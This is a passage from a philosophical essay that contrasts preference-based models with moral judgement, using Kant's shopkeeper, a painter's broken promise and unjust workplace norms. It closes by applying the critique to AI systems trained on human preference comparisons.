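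Kopp thinks the real dispute is about paternalism. Economists and philosophers could agree on a list of things that make a life go well, including friendship, self-esteem and religious belief, but economists let each person's choices determine how much each item counts. Avoiding paternalism is a serious reason to use choices, because officials who override them often know less about people's lives than the people themselves. But it would not be paternalistic to believe Mari if she said she would rather rest. An adviser who insisted that she really preferred to work, because she always stayed until eleven, would be overriding her judgement.

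### The honest shopkeeper

Ethical appraisal depends on motives even when nobody's welfare is at stake. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. The shopkeeper may do this because he thinks cheating is wrong, or because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says that if the motive is business, the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and that his honesty has no moral worth.

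Some people find this harsh, since there is nothing shameful about wanting customers to come back. But most would trust the two kinds of shopkeeper differently. If a tourist who does not understand the currency and will never return pays with a large note, the shopkeeper who cares only about his reputation has no reason to give the right change.

Such a test would not expose a shopkeeper who is honest only out of fear, because he believes God sees every sale and will punish every fraud. He expects to lose by cheating in every situation he thinks he could face, so his choices may match those of a man who cares about his customers and would never consider cheating anyone. An observer could tell them apart only if the first man lost his faith. Until then, the same preference ranking represents both men, despite their different motives.

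The motive matters less to the child who buys the bread. Neither shopkeeper has cheated her, so she has no complaint against either.

### What the painter owes afterwards

Suppose the painter breaks her promise on Saturday because someone offers her £600. A ranking can represent this easily, since she prefers earning £600 and breaking the promise to earning £200 and keeping it. Her neighbour's flat stays unpainted, as it would have if she had never promised to paint it, but he now has grounds for complaint because she promised.

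Because she promised, she owes her neighbour an apology and probably some help in getting the flat painted. If another decorator charges £280, she might pay the extra £80, but she would still owe him the apology. If she sent £80 without a word, he could reasonably object that she was treating the money as the price of breaking her promise, as some parents in Haifa may have treated the fine as the price of being late.

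If a painter breaks her promise to paint her neighbour's flat on Saturday because she has taken another customer, the complaint is his, just as a child would have a complaint against a trustee who lent out the child's inheritance. The neighbour could have released her from the promise before Saturday, and he can forgive her afterwards. His sister may be just as annoyed about the flat, but she can do neither. Even if the new customer were a hospital that urgently needed a ward painted, and strangers might benefit far more than the neighbour lost, the painter would still owe him an explanation.

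This remains true even when she is right to break the promise. Suppose her son has an accident on Saturday morning and she takes him to hospital. Hardly anyone would say that she acted wrongly, but she should still call the neighbour when she can, explain, and offer him another day. Philosophers sometimes say that such an obligation leaves a remainder. A ranking places going to hospital above painting the flat, but it does not show that she still has something to do for the neighbour.

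A modeller can add options for Sunday, such as apologising, sending £80 or doing nothing, and may then predict very well what the painter will do. But if she does nothing, the model treats that as her preference and leaves out the neighbour's complaint that she should have done something.

Defenders of preference models can reply that they never claimed to supply any of this, so its absence is not a fault in the models. Gul and Pesendorfer want to predict choices, and Binmore does not claim that utilities measure virtue. Preferences also help with some ethical tasks. Knowing how much the neighbour minded waiting helps in deciding what compensation would be fair, and his willingness to pay for a quick replacement is some evidence of how much he minded.

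This is a good reply for economists who only make predictions. A philosopher who thinks that satisfying preferences is the only thing valuable in itself cannot use it, and neither can an official who treats the result of a cost-benefit analysis as the whole case for a dam. Both use preference rankings to judge what people should do, so they have to explain whether and why motives, apologies and complaints matter. They might argue that these matter only because of their effects on people's preferences, but that is a substantial moral theory that needs its own defence, because observing choices does not support it.

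### Norms that are themselves wrong

Recording norms as well as preferences would not settle who has wronged whom, because a norm in force may be unjustified, as the hospital's norm of silence about errors is. A colleague who went home at six would owe the others an apology under the norms of Mari's office, but that is no reason to think she wronged them.

Asking husbands whether they privately support a norm against women working could show how hard the norm would be to change, but not whether it is fair to their wives. In the Saudi experiment, most of the young men did not think women should have to stay at home, and correcting their mistake about one another's views changed what some of them did. In a country where 87 per cent of men privately opposed women working and everyone knew it, there would be no such mistake to correct, and publishing the figures would not help any woman find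 a job. If it is unjust to stop women from working in Saudi Arabia, it is surely no less unjust in this second country.

Some requirements to work late are justified. If Mari were a nurse and nobody else could look after her patients until eleven, she might really have a duty to stay. The hospital and the office differ in the reasons for the rule, though colleagues in both places may feel just as strongly about it and frown as hard at anyone who leaves.

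### Systems trained on human preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies this criticism to artificial intelligence. Developers often train a system by asking people which of two responses they prefer, fitting a numerical reward to their answers, and adjusting the system to increase that reward. In a common model, the probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses the option with higher utility.

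If Mari could leave only at six or eleven, and left at eleven on 95 days out of 100, this model with β = 1 would give eleven a utility about 2.9 higher than six, the natural logarithm of 95/5. A system that tried to satisfy these inferred preferences would help her stay late. The model allows for occasional errors, but not for a duty that regularly keeps her from doing what she would like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler models will not rule out that people are minimising the satisfaction of their preferences. Rubinstein and Salant's example of a man who always chose what made him least happy posed the same problem.

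"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that developers align a system with standards that suit its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate and agree on those standards. It also recommends that developers distinguish judgements about a particular norm from preferences. A person can judge one reply more polite than another without preferring to receive it. The paper describes itself as a critical review and a research agenda, and does not claim a decisive argument for any one of its theses.

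A role would specify whose interests such a system should serve, as the office of trustee does for a person, and a record of choices lacks this information. But a role can come with bad standards. If a hospital's managers and surgeons set the rules together for a system that writes up operations, they might well agree to leave out errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object that patients have a stake too and should take part in the agreement. That seems right, but the reason to include patients is that the errors happen to them, and this would be a good reason even in a hospital where nobody had ever accepted it.
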